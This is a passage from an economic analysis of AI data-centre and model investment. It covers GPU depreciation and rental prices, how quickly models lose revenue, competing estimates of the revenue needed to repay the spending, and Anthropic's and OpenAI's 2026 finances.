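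People can also disagree about what counts as maintenance. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a company can replace its 2023 computing capacity for much less than it originally paid. But it will have to spend far more to keep its position against rivals buying the newest chips. Rajgopal traces this broader definition to Warren Buffett, who counted whatever a business must spend to hold its competitive position and sales volume. Brightman's estimate makes more sense as a measure of the cost of staying competitive than of the cost of keeping the same capacity.

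The share of spending that goes into growth depends on how fast spending is rising. If spending grows steadily at a rate g and equipment loses a fraction δ of its value each year, the share that adds to the total is

g / (g + δ)

Zhang and colleagues use this formula for AI models, but it works for any asset. With δ at 25%, two thirds of spending adds to the total if spending grows by 50% a year, but only 29% does if it grows by 10%. If spending stays flat for long enough, all of it goes into replacement. The analysts in Vanguard's survey expect roughly flat spending from 2027 through 2030. If they are right, companies waiting for transformative AI would together spend more than a trillion dollars a year, and a growing share of it would only replace existing assets.

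### Why older chips became more valuable in 2026

The H100 chip lost most of its rental value and then regained some of it. It rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, when chips were scarce, but a one-year contract cost only $1.70 an hour by October 2025. The contract price then rose by almost 40% in five months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed contracts lasting until 2028. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also arranges some of these deals, but later figures from other sources also show prices rising.

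By mid-October 2026, H100s were changing hands at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The shortage did not help every chip. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median advertised rent for chips of different ages:

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
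| Released 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The mix of listings changes from month to month, so small movements mean little. But the oldest group lost about 40% in two years, even during a severe shortage.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, explains the reversal by comparing two markets. In the first, customers can buy as many new chips as they like. Each generation does three or four times the work of the last for 1.5 to two times the price, so nobody will pay much for an old chip. Patel says an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027.

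In the second market, new chips are sold out. Customers must rent an old chip or go without, so the rent can rise towards what they can earn with it. That amount has grown because newer AI models let the same H100 produce more and better text than it could with GPT-4. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, including its purchase price, and knows of labs that have agreed to pay $2.40 an hour for two or three more years.

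A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's economic life, whereas a shortage of chips lengthens it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that the owner of a data centre with a fixed power supply has to choose which chips to run. If new chips earn several times as much per kilowatt, running the old ones means giving up that income. An old chip that still works may then be worth almost nothing to its owner, even though renting it out would cover its electricity bill.

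The 2026 reversal is good evidence against a fixed three-year chip life but weak evidence for a ten-year one. Even after the rebound, H100 rents were about a third of their 2023 peak. Chip makers respond to high prices by producing more, and on the plateau path that extra supply would arrive just as demand stalled. Older chips would hold their value best on the steady-growth path, if demand kept outrunning supply, but even then their owners would eventually want the space and power for newer hardware.

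### A $40 billion site after ten years

In an invented example, a company spends $40 billion on a site and adds nothing afterwards. Computing equipment makes up 80% of the spending and loses 25% of its remaining value each year. Buildings and power systems make up the other 20% and lose 4% a year.

| Years after opening | Equipment, $ billions | Buildings and power, $ billions | Total, $ billions |
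|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The site loses $8.3 billion of value in its first year. This loss is the largest part of its user cost, which is the amount the assets must earn each year above running costs to cover depreciation and the required return. After ten years the site is worth about $7 billion, of which less than $2 billion is equipment. Discounted to the present, that remaining value is $3.3 billion at a rate of 8%, or $1.8 billion at 15%, so it can justify less than a tenth of the original price.

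Different assumptions change the total more than the conclusion. If equipment lost only 18% of its value a year, the rate at which A100 rents fell, it would be worth $4.4 billion after ten years. If it lost 48% a year, the rate at which V100 resale prices fell, it would be worth about $50 million. Equipment may also be a smaller part of the cost. 李 puts it at around two thirds, and servers and networking made up 65% of Alphabet's recent investment. With a 65% share, the site would be worth $10.8 billion after ten years, of which equipment would still be only $1.5 billion.

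The 4% rate for buildings is slightly optimistic. ARPU reports that Goldman Sachs assumes data-centre buildings last 20 years and power infrastructure 25. A building that loses value evenly over 20 years would retain half its value after ten, compared with two thirds in the example. New chips may also need cooling and electrical systems that the old building cannot provide without expensive work.

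The grid connection is probably the site's most useful asset in year ten. Getting one takes five to seven years in many regions, according to Brightman, so a company that already has power could install new chips well before a rival that has to apply. The land and building shell would help for the same reason. They are also the cheaper part of the site, so a company can prepare for the late arrival of transformative AI without buying all the equipment now.

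Any of the original chips still in place would suit only undemanding jobs, and only where electricity is cheap. In the cluster that Cao and colleagues built, running a medium-sized language model on V100s emitted over 40 times as much carbon per unit of text as running it on current hardware, mostly because of the electricity used. A severe enough chip shortage in 2036 could make old chips worth using, but their owner would have to store or run them for a decade in the hope of a shortage.

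To keep the site competitive throughout the wait, the company would have to hold the equipment's value at $32 billion, which would cost another $8 billion a year, or $80 billion over the decade. It would then own modern chips when transformative AI arrived, but would have paid for them mostly in the 2030s.

### How fast models lose revenue

A trained model does not wear out, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same, but it loses customers when better models appear. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 labs between February 2024 and October 2026, and matched them to prices and test scores.

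Frontier versions here are those that ranked in the top tenth for capability when they were released. From its fourth week on sale, after the initial rush of adoption, the typical frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share, and the lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts had almost no effect.

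A model version can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so versions still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the labs did. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, these versions' revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

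To value a version, Zhang and colleagues multiply its revenue in week four, expressed as a yearly rate, by

M = (1/52) × Σ ρ(a) × e^((g – r)(a – 4)/52)

Here a is the version's age in weeks, and ρ(a) is its share at that age divided by its share in week four. The market grows at a continuous rate g, and r is the discount rate, which they set at 10%. The formula adds up weekly revenue over the version's life, raising each week's figure for market growth and discounting it for delay. M is the present value of that revenue, measured in years of sales at the week-four rate.

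| Market growth in a year | M, in years of revenue | Yearly revenue needed in week four to repay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.2 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $3.1 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $2.6 billion |
| About 12-fold | 1.20 | $1.4 billion |

The last column assumes the lab keeps 60% of revenue after paying to run the model. Even in the fastest-growing market, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would have to reach sales of $1.4 billion a year, as an annualized rate, within a month of launch.

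The first row fits the slow-adoption path better than the plateau path. Its multiple of 0.40 is for a stagnant market in which rivals keep releasing better models, but on a plateau they would have few better models to release. In the study's model of demand, a version's share shrinks at a yearly rate of θ(1 – s)c, where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own share and c is the speed at which the frontier advances. If c fell to zero, the share would stop shrinking and an existing model could earn for years, although rivals with equally good models might force its price down.

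The marketplace data probably overstate how quickly a typical business changes models, because the marketplace's customers can switch by editing one line of code and about half of their usage is programming. A frontier version loses half of its share in programming in nine weeks, compared with about seven months in role-play, and there was no measurable decline in translation. Large companies that have tested and integrated a model should also switch more slowly. However, labs usually move users of their own chatbots to a new model on the day of release.

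Labs can keep investing despite these figures because they do not need each version to repay its own cost. They build several versions from one expensive round of initial training and carry data, methods and infrastructure to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the whole series of versions as a single investment. A lab's lead over its main rivals shrinks by about 39–50% a year, much more slowly than a single version's share.

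That is still faster than chips lose value, and the lab keeps its customers only if it keeps releasing new models. The study's formula implies that a leading lab that stopped would lose about 87% of its market share within a year. A model trained in 2026 will earn nothing in 2036, so a lab could benefit from a late transformation only through its ability to train new models, which it has to keep paying for throughout the delay.

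## How much revenue the equipment must bring in

If transformative AI is more than ten years away, ordinary customers have to pay for the equipment in the meantime. Published estimates of how much they must pay range from $180 billion to $2 trillion, but they measure different things. They differ in whether the money must be earned each year or over the equipment's whole life, whether they cover one year's purchases or everything the companies will have installed, and whether they count revenue or gross profit. Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity, before depreciation.

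### Cahn's doubling rule

The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn, an investor who published it for the venture-capital firm Sequoia. In *AI's $200B Question* (2023), Cahn started from Nvidia's GPU sales, which were heading for $50 billion a year, and doubled the figure twice:

1. Each dollar spent on GPUs requires about another dollar to run them in a data centre, so $50 billion of GPUs means $100 billion of spending.
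2. The business that uses the GPUs needs a 50% margin, so computing can take up only half of its revenue. It therefore has to collect $200 billion from its customers.

Cahn has updated the result each year. Dividing the later results by four gives the GPU sales behind them.

| Date | Nvidia's GPU sales, yearly rate | Lifetime revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
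| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), also reaches $1.5 trillion more simply, by doubling the hyperscalers' expected 2026 capex of about $750 billion. The four results add up to Cahn's estimate of roughly $3 trillion for everything bought since ChatGPT's launch. That sum is slightly too high because Nvidia's sales were rising, which put the yearly rate at each date above the previous twelve months' sales.

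The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life, or $250 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. A Tom's Hardware headline gave the 2024 figure as $600 billion "per year". An annual figure would eventually be right if spending stayed level. After six years of buying $750 billion of equipment annually, the companies would have six years' worth of purchases in service, and each year's worth would need to bring in $250 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion a year in total.

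This also affects the revenue gaps Cahn reported, $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024. *AI's $600B Question* (2024) calculates the second gap by subtracting a generous guess at the industry's yearly AI revenue from the revenue the equipment must bring in over its lifetime. This is fair if the industry spends the same amount every year, but it exaggerates the gap during a rapid expansion, when most of the equipment has only just started to earn revenue.

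A weakness in the other direction is that the rule ignores the time value of money. Suppose customers pay the $1.5 trillion evenly over six years and half of it goes to the equipment's owner. The owner receives $125 billion a year, which adds up to the original $750 billion and leaves no return at all. The level yearly payment that repays a cost C over n years with a return of r is

payment = C × r / (1 – (1 + r)^–n)

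For $750 billion over six years, this comes to $162 billion a year at 8% and $198 billion at 15%. The owner would need 65% or 79% of what customers pay, and the rest would have to cover electricity, the AI lab's staff and any profit for the lab. Cahn's first version explicitly left out a profit for cloud companies, and the latest one uses a single 50% margin to cover both the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product, so the $1.5 trillion is closer to a minimum than to a comfortable target.

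Cahn expects the GPU version of the rule to increasingly underestimate the required revenue, because it leaves out Google's chips and other custom designs, and because memory has become much more expensive. The capex version overestimates it, because some capex doesn't go into AI. Subtracting 2022 capex lowers the requirement to about $1.2 trillion.

### Paying the equipment off in five years

Tunguz (2026), in *The 12x Bet on AI*, calculates a yearly requirement directly. The calculation covers $431 billion of AI capex, a five-year life, 5% interest and a 60% gross margin:

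- Depreciation: $431 billion / 5 = $86 billion a year
- Interest: 5% of $431 billion = $22 billion a year
- Revenue: ($86 billion + $22 billion) / 0.60 = $180 billion a year

With a three-year life, the requirement rises to $276 billion a year. The total required over the equipment's life is similar in both cases, about $900 billion with the longer life and $830 billion with the shorter one. Both totals are roughly twice the capex, as in Cahn's rule. A shorter life mainly means that the owner has to earn the revenue and replace the equipment sooner.

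The 5% rate is what a hyperscaler pays its lenders, and shareholders expect a higher return. At a 15% return, with level payments over five years, the equipment would have to bring in $214 billion a year. Tunguz also points out that the calculation counts only direct AI revenue. Companies use some of the equipment to improve search results, recommendations and their own engineering, and those benefits appear in the results of older lines of business. The omission matters most for Meta, which builds largely for its own products.

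### The user cost of everything installed

User cost is a better tool for equipment of mixed ages, because it starts from what the equipment is worth now. If K is the value of the surviving equipment, r the required return and δ the yearly rate of depreciation, then

required gross profit = (r + δ) × K

An owner who earns this amount every year gets exactly the required return. With no further purchases, the equipment is worth K(1 – δ) after one year, K(1 – δ)² after two, and so on. The required profits shrink at the same pace, and their present value is

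Σ (r + δ) × K × (1 – δ)^(t – 1) / (1 + r)^t = K

where t runs over all future years. The profits are worth just what the equipment is worth, so the NPV is zero. Anything less means a loss.

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) prices a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for the building and power supply and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. Suppose the building and power supply lose 5% of their value a year, the computing equipment loses 20%, and investors require an 8% annual return. Each year, the building and power supply must then earn 13% of their price, or $0.34 billion, and the computing equipment 28%, or $1.57 billion. The campus therefore needs to bring in about $1.9 billion a year above its running costs. Computing equipment accounts for more than four fifths of that amount, although it makes up only two thirds of the purchase price.

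*The biggest bet in history* applies the same method to the five hyperscalers. They will have bought about $2.45 trillion of assets from 2024 through 2027, and the post estimates that $1.67 trillion of that value will remain. To cover 25% annual depreciation ($417 billion) and a 15% return ($250 billion), the equipment must earn $667 billion a year above running costs. For comparison, US employers spend about $450 billion a year on pay and benefits for all their software developers.

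The post also includes a case with a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15%, for a total of 23% instead of 40%. Slower depreciation leaves a larger stock of equipment, about $2.1 trillion instead of $1.67 trillion, so the requirement is $480–500 billion. Applying 23% to the original stock would give only $384 billion.

The $1.67 trillion itself is open to question. It equals the stock of AI capital in Wachter and Wachter's model, which makes the simplifying assumption that the companies carried out the whole expansion in the first year and afterwards only replaced what they lost. In fact they are making three quarters of the purchases in 2026 and 2027, so the equipment will have had less time to lose value. Following each year's purchases separately gives a larger stock:

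| Year of purchase | Price, $ billions | Value at end of 2027, losing 25% a year | Value at end of 2027, losing 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 95 | 139 |
| 2025 | 381 | 214 | 275 |
| 2026 | 755 | 566 | 642 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Total | 2,452 | 1,966 | 2,146 |

The equipment would then have to bring in $786 billion a year under the stricter assumptions and still $494 billion under the gentler ones. Leaving out $155 billion a year of purchases unrelated to AI lowers either figure by a little over a fifth, which brings the stricter one to $617 billion. The post's $667 billion is therefore reasonable, partly because its two simplifications roughly cancel each other out.

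The choice of depreciation rate is harder to settle. The post defends 15% by pointing to the resale value of used GPUs, but the A100 and V100 lost between 27% and 48% of their resale price a year. A better argument for a low rate is that buildings and power supplies last longer than chips. Wachter and Wachter get their alternative rate of 15% by averaging 5% for buildings and power, weighted one-third, and 20% for computing equipment, weighted two-thirds. A rate of 25% for computing equipment fits the resale evidence better and raises the average to about 18%. The stock at the end of 2027 would then be $2.09 trillion, and it would have to earn about $540 billion a year if the required return is 8%, or $690 billion if the required return is 15%.

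### JPMorgan's perpetuity and Bain's ratio

JPMorgan's November 2025 report, *AI Capex – Financing the Investment Cycle*, estimates that a 10% return on the bank's modelled AI investments through 2030 would take about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management later described the $650 billion as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current" AI investments, which makes it sound like a requirement for equipment already in place, but the original estimate includes several more years of building.

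In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of worldwide AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). If the required revenue rose in proportion, it is now about $700 billion.

The original figure of $650 billion in yearly revenue is surprisingly low for a $5.1 trillion investment. A perpetuity is an income that continues forever, and its present value is the yearly income divided by the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, a perpetuity worth $5.1 trillion has to pay investors $510 billion a year. That leaves $140 billion of the revenue for electricity, staff and new equipment. Even if all of it went on new equipment, it would replace less than 3% of the original investment each year. Unless the money for replacement comes from another budget, the revenue could not continue for long, let alone forever.

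Calculating revenue from user cost gives a much higher requirement than JPMorgan's for a similar amount of spending. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $5.4 trillion on capex from 2026 through 2030. If their equipment lost 18% of its value each year, about $3.9 trillion of value would remain at the end of 2030. To cover that depreciation and JPMorgan's 10% return, the equipment would have to earn 28% of its value, or $1.1 trillion a year. At Tunguz's 60% margin, that would require $1.8 trillion of annual revenue, almost three times JPMorgan's figure.

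*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, projects that the world could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and that building the data centres for it would cost about $500 billion a year. Bain estimates that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion of revenue a year to support that spending. Even if companies moved all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud, and also reinvested what AI might save them on sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would be $800 billion short of the required revenue.

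Bain's ratio describes a cloud business that can comfortably pay for its own growth. That business's revenue also covers salespeople, software and other costs largely unrelated to the servers. A company could spend more than a quarter of its revenue on equipment and still earn its required return, so $2 trillion is not a break-even point. The 2025 forecast of yearly capex is also out of date, since the five hyperscalers alone are spending far more than $500 billion in 2026.

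### The estimates on one basis

To compare the methods, suppose the companies spend $750 billion every year until the equipment they lose each year equals the equipment they buy. If yearly purchases are I, the stock settles at I / δ and the required gross profit at

(r + δ) × I / δ = I × (1 + r / δ)

With a 15% return and 25% depreciation, the required gross profit is 1.6 times yearly capex, or $1.2 trillion. The last column of the table shows the revenue needed to earn the gross profit at a 60% margin, with the other estimates scaled in proportion to yearly capex. JPMorgan's estimate is treated as five years of spending at about $1 trillion a year.

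| Estimate | Purchases covered | Published result | What the result measures | Yearly revenue if capex stays at $750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn | One year, $750 billion | $1.5 trillion | Lifetime revenue | $1.5 trillion |
| Tunguz | One year, $431 billion | $180 billion | Yearly revenue for five years | $1.6 trillion |
| *The biggest bet in history*, 15% return | 2024–2027, $2.45 trillion | $667 billion | Yearly gross profit | $2.0 trillion |
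| *The biggest bet in history*, 8% return | 2024–2027, $2.45 trillion | $480–500 billion | Yearly gross profit | $1.9 trillion |
| JPMorgan | Through 2030, over $5 trillion | $650 billion | Yearly revenue forever | $0.5 trillion |
| Bain | Each year, $500 billion | $2 trillion | Yearly revenue | $3.0 trillion |

The estimates now differ much less. Cahn's, Tunguz's and both versions of the user-cost estimate fall between $1.5 and $2.0 trillion. JPMorgan's is far lower because it includes almost nothing for replacing equipment, and Bain's is higher because it covers a whole cloud business.

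The gentler user-cost case lowers the required revenue only a little in the long run. Slower depreciation reduces the yearly cost of each dollar of equipment, but the same capex then sustains a larger stock of equipment, and investors want a return on all of it. The larger stock also provides more computing to sell, so the revenue should be easier to earn.

The margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, matters more. At a 50% margin, the user-cost estimate with a 15% return would rise from $2.0 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and at 75% it would fall to $1.6 trillion. All these amounts count only money from final customers. If a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab pays $60 of it to a data-centre owner, the industry has earned $100, although the two companies together report $160 in revenue.

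### Ten more years of stopping, holding or growing

The level-spending case would take years to reach, and the companies may not keep their spending level. The next table starts with the equipment the hyperscalers bought from 2024 through 2026 and shows what the surviving stock must earn under three spending paths. Each range compares an 8% return and 15% depreciation with a 15% return and 25% depreciation.

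| Capex after 2026 | Gross profit needed in 2027, $ billions | In 2031 | In 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 290–470 | about 150 | 35–65 |
| Stays at $755 billion a year | 290–470 | 700–970 | 960–1,150 |
| Grows by 16% a year | 290–470 | 980–1,420 | 2,370–3,200 |

If building stops, the required revenue falls quickly because there is less and less equipment left to pay for. This is roughly the plateau path, except that hyperscalers would still be receiving equipment they had already ordered. The danger is a revenue shortfall in the early years. At a 15% required return, a $100 billion shortfall in 2027 would grow to $200 billion by 2032. By then, with 25% depreciation, all the equipment bought by 2026 would be worth less than $280 billion, so it would have little chance of making up the loss.

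If spending stays level, the required gross profit still more than doubles by 2036, because each year's purchases add to older equipment that must also earn a return. At the $1.1–1.2 trillion a year that analysts expect for the late 2020s, it would eventually reach about $1.8 trillion. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies cut spending to $441 billion a year if productivity doesn't jump again. The required gross profit would then settle at about $700 billion.

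The 16% growth rate comes from a Goldman Sachs projection. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the projection has yearly AI capex rising from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Continuing at that pace until 2036 is an extrapolation. The required gross profit would grow by about 24–27% a year, faster than capex, because the stock of equipment would still be catching up with the recent surge in purchases. At a 60% margin, customers would have to pay between $4.0 and $5.3 trillion in 2036, before any transformation of the economy. Even if Amazon's cloud division reached Jassy's trillion dollars of annual revenue by then, and all of it counted toward this total, it would cover only a fifth to a quarter.

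Companies do not have to commit in 2026 to a decade of growth. The figures for stopping show that the equipment bought by the end of 2026 must earn $290–470 billion of gross profit in 2027, whatever they buy later. The larger amounts in the table come from purchases that the companies can still reduce if customers do not appear.

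## What current AI models earn

The two leading AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. The hyperscalers' existing equipment must earn $290–470 billion of gross profit in 2027, and at a 60% margin, customers would need to spend $480–780 billion that year to provide it. The labs' sales are well short of that, but they are growing several-fold a year, and other companies also earn money from AI.

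### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. OpenAI is not yet listed, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects its figures from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people who know the results. The adjusted result in the table leaves out some costs, such as staff pay in shares, and a few entries are calculated from published growth rates and margins.

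| $ billions | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic adjusted operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 1.4 | – | about 3.5 | – |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | –0.6 | 5.7 | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | +2.2 | 6.7 | –10.1 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | +2.5 | 10.0 | –10.9 |

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned just over two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion. After all its other expenses, it made an operating profit of $974 million, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

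In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, after growing by 144% in the second, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the updated filing, in which the company attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If the short-term computing had cost half as much, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

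*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more.

Anthropic reported a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of how its business is doing. The loss arose mostly because the company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

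OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its costs. In the third quarter it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the recovery in sales to new models, large price cuts and AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Advertising contributes little so far. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that advertising revenue was at a yearly rate of $1 billion in August, and that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue.

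The two labs' revenues are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and count the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was about $70 billion instead of $50 billion. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives $14 billion, which brings the two labs' combined revenue for the quarter to $31 billion, or roughly $125 billion a year.

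### Cloud revenue and double counting

Adding the hyperscalers' cloud sales to this total would count some of the money twice. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own equipment in the first half of 2026, so it must have rented nearly all its computing. The $5.6 billion it spent on computing in the second quarter was mostly revenue for data-centre owners. Adding that spending to Anthropic's own revenue would give $17.2 billion, although customers paid only $11.6 billion. If one of those owners had rented chips from a neocloud, the neocloud would have recorded some of the same money as revenue a third time.

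Only what final customers pay should count towards the required revenue. A bank that rents chips from Amazon to run its own model is a final customer, so its rent counts. Cloud companies rarely separate this revenue from the rest, though. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, and Google's more than doubled its revenue in a year, but both also sell ordinary storage and hosting, as well as computing to AI labs.

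Some cloud revenue comes from investors in AI labs rather than from AI customers. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it needed investors' money to pay its suppliers. Anthropic also raised $79 billion before fees in November by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Cloud revenue funded this way shows that investors are willing to fund labs, but the equipment will eventually need customers who are willing to pay.

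Order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that a supplier has yet to fulfil, have the same weakness. Anthropic has committed roughly $895 billion to its suppliers, including about $121 billion to Google's cloud. The $121 billion is future sales for Google, but Anthropic can pay it only if its own sales grow or investors provide the cash. An analyst who treats both Anthropic's expected revenue and Google's backlog as evidence of future demand is counting the same forecast twice.

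### Gains in advertising and search

AI also raises income from advertising and search, but no company reports these gains separately. If AI raises a company's $200 billion in annual advertising sales by 5%, the company gains $10 billion a year, nearly all of it profit before computing costs.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that he thinks gains like these are larger than the labs' own. He repeated a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. He believes Meta earns far more from using the models to improve its advertising than Anthropic earns from selling them.

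Meta's revenue grew strongly in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which fits his view, but its costs grew much faster. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the revenue growth would have happened without AI. In search, where Alphabet's growth has slowed, some of the gain from AI may only replace existing income, since people who read an AI summary may click on fewer advertisements.

A fair test of the spending should allow for these unreported gains, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Doubling the labs' $125 billion to $250 billion is a simple way to do so, and it also covers the Gemini models, Microsoft's AI products and smaller sellers. The doubling is a guess because nobody publishes the total.

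### Profitable models and unprofitable labs

A lab can make money on every model it trains and still lose money every year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei illustrated this with invented numbers when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. A lab trains a model for $1 billion. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But the lab also spends $10 billion that second year training a successor, so the company loses $7 billion that year.

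If T is the cost of training last year's model, k is what that model earns after running costs as a multiple of T, and g is how many times more the next model costs, then the lab's result for the year is

(k – g) × T

In Amodei's example, k is 3 and g is 10. The lab would make $1 billion if the next model cost twice as much as the current one, and $2 billion if it cost the same. It loses money because training costs are growing so fast, and Amodei expects that growth to level off eventually because the economy cannot support it forever.

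Dwarkesh Patel objected that training the next model is part of the business. He argued that a lab that stopped training would profit for a couple of months, then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. Sales on the OpenRouter marketplace support his argument, since they suggest that a leading lab that stopped releasing models would lose most of its market share within a year. Training is therefore better treated as a running cost, at least while rivals keep improving.

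Amodei's second example does treat it that way. A lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to training, and the lab makes $50 billion. In general, if the lab spends C on computing, uses a share s to serve customers, and earns m dollars for each dollar of that serving capacity, its profit is

C × (m × s – 1)

With m at 3, the lab breaks even when one third of its computing serves customers. If weak demand means that only a quarter does, revenue is $75 billion and the lab loses $25 billion. The lab has to order computing a year or two in advance, so whether it makes a profit or a loss depends mostly on whether it underestimated or overestimated demand. If it overestimated, researchers can use the spare capacity for training, but that capacity brings in no revenue that year.

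The formula leaves out salaries, sales costs and other expenses, and Anthropic's second quarter shows how much they matter. Dylan Patel estimates that labs have been using about 40% of their computing to serve customers and 60% for research and training. On that split, Anthropic took in about $5.20 for each dollar of computing used to serve customers, far above the $3 in Amodei's example. But it also had about $5 billion of other costs, so it needed $1.90 of revenue for each dollar of total computing to break even, and it took in $2.08. If it had used 36% of its computing to serve customers, at the same $5.20 per dollar, it would have made almost no profit.

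The third quarter fits Amodei's account less well. Anthropic had too little long-term capacity, which by his reasoning should have made it more profitable, but it bought expensive short-term computing and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Underestimating demand raises profits only if a lab accepts the shortage, and a lab with strong rivals may not want to turn customers away.

A ten-year delay could help the labs but hurt their suppliers. On the plateau path, where larger training runs bring little improvement, labs could cut research and training and keep more of their revenue. Dylan Patel estimates that this work takes about 60% of their computing, so data-centre owners could lose more than half of the labs' demand even if the labs kept every customer.

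### What one gigawatt earns

The figures for a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, show the same difference between labs and owners. Dylan Patel says that one gigawatt of AI equipment costs $40–50 billion and usually rents for $10–15 billion a year. He also says that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX, which also owns data centres, has rented capacity to Anthropic and Google at $25–40 billion per gigawatt.

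| Yearly income from one gigawatt | Payback if it costs $40 billion | Payback if it costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (low end of usual rent) | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| $15 billion (high end of usual rent) | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| $25 billion (SpaceX, low end) | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| $40 billion (SpaceX, high end) | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| $50 billion (lab revenue) | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

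At the usual rent, payback takes about three to five years before running costs, compared with about one year at the lab's revenue. Claims that AI data centres pay for themselves within a few quarters rely on the bottom rows of the table. Dylan Patel describes SpaceX as reasoning this way, saying it can recover its entire capex in a year at such prices.

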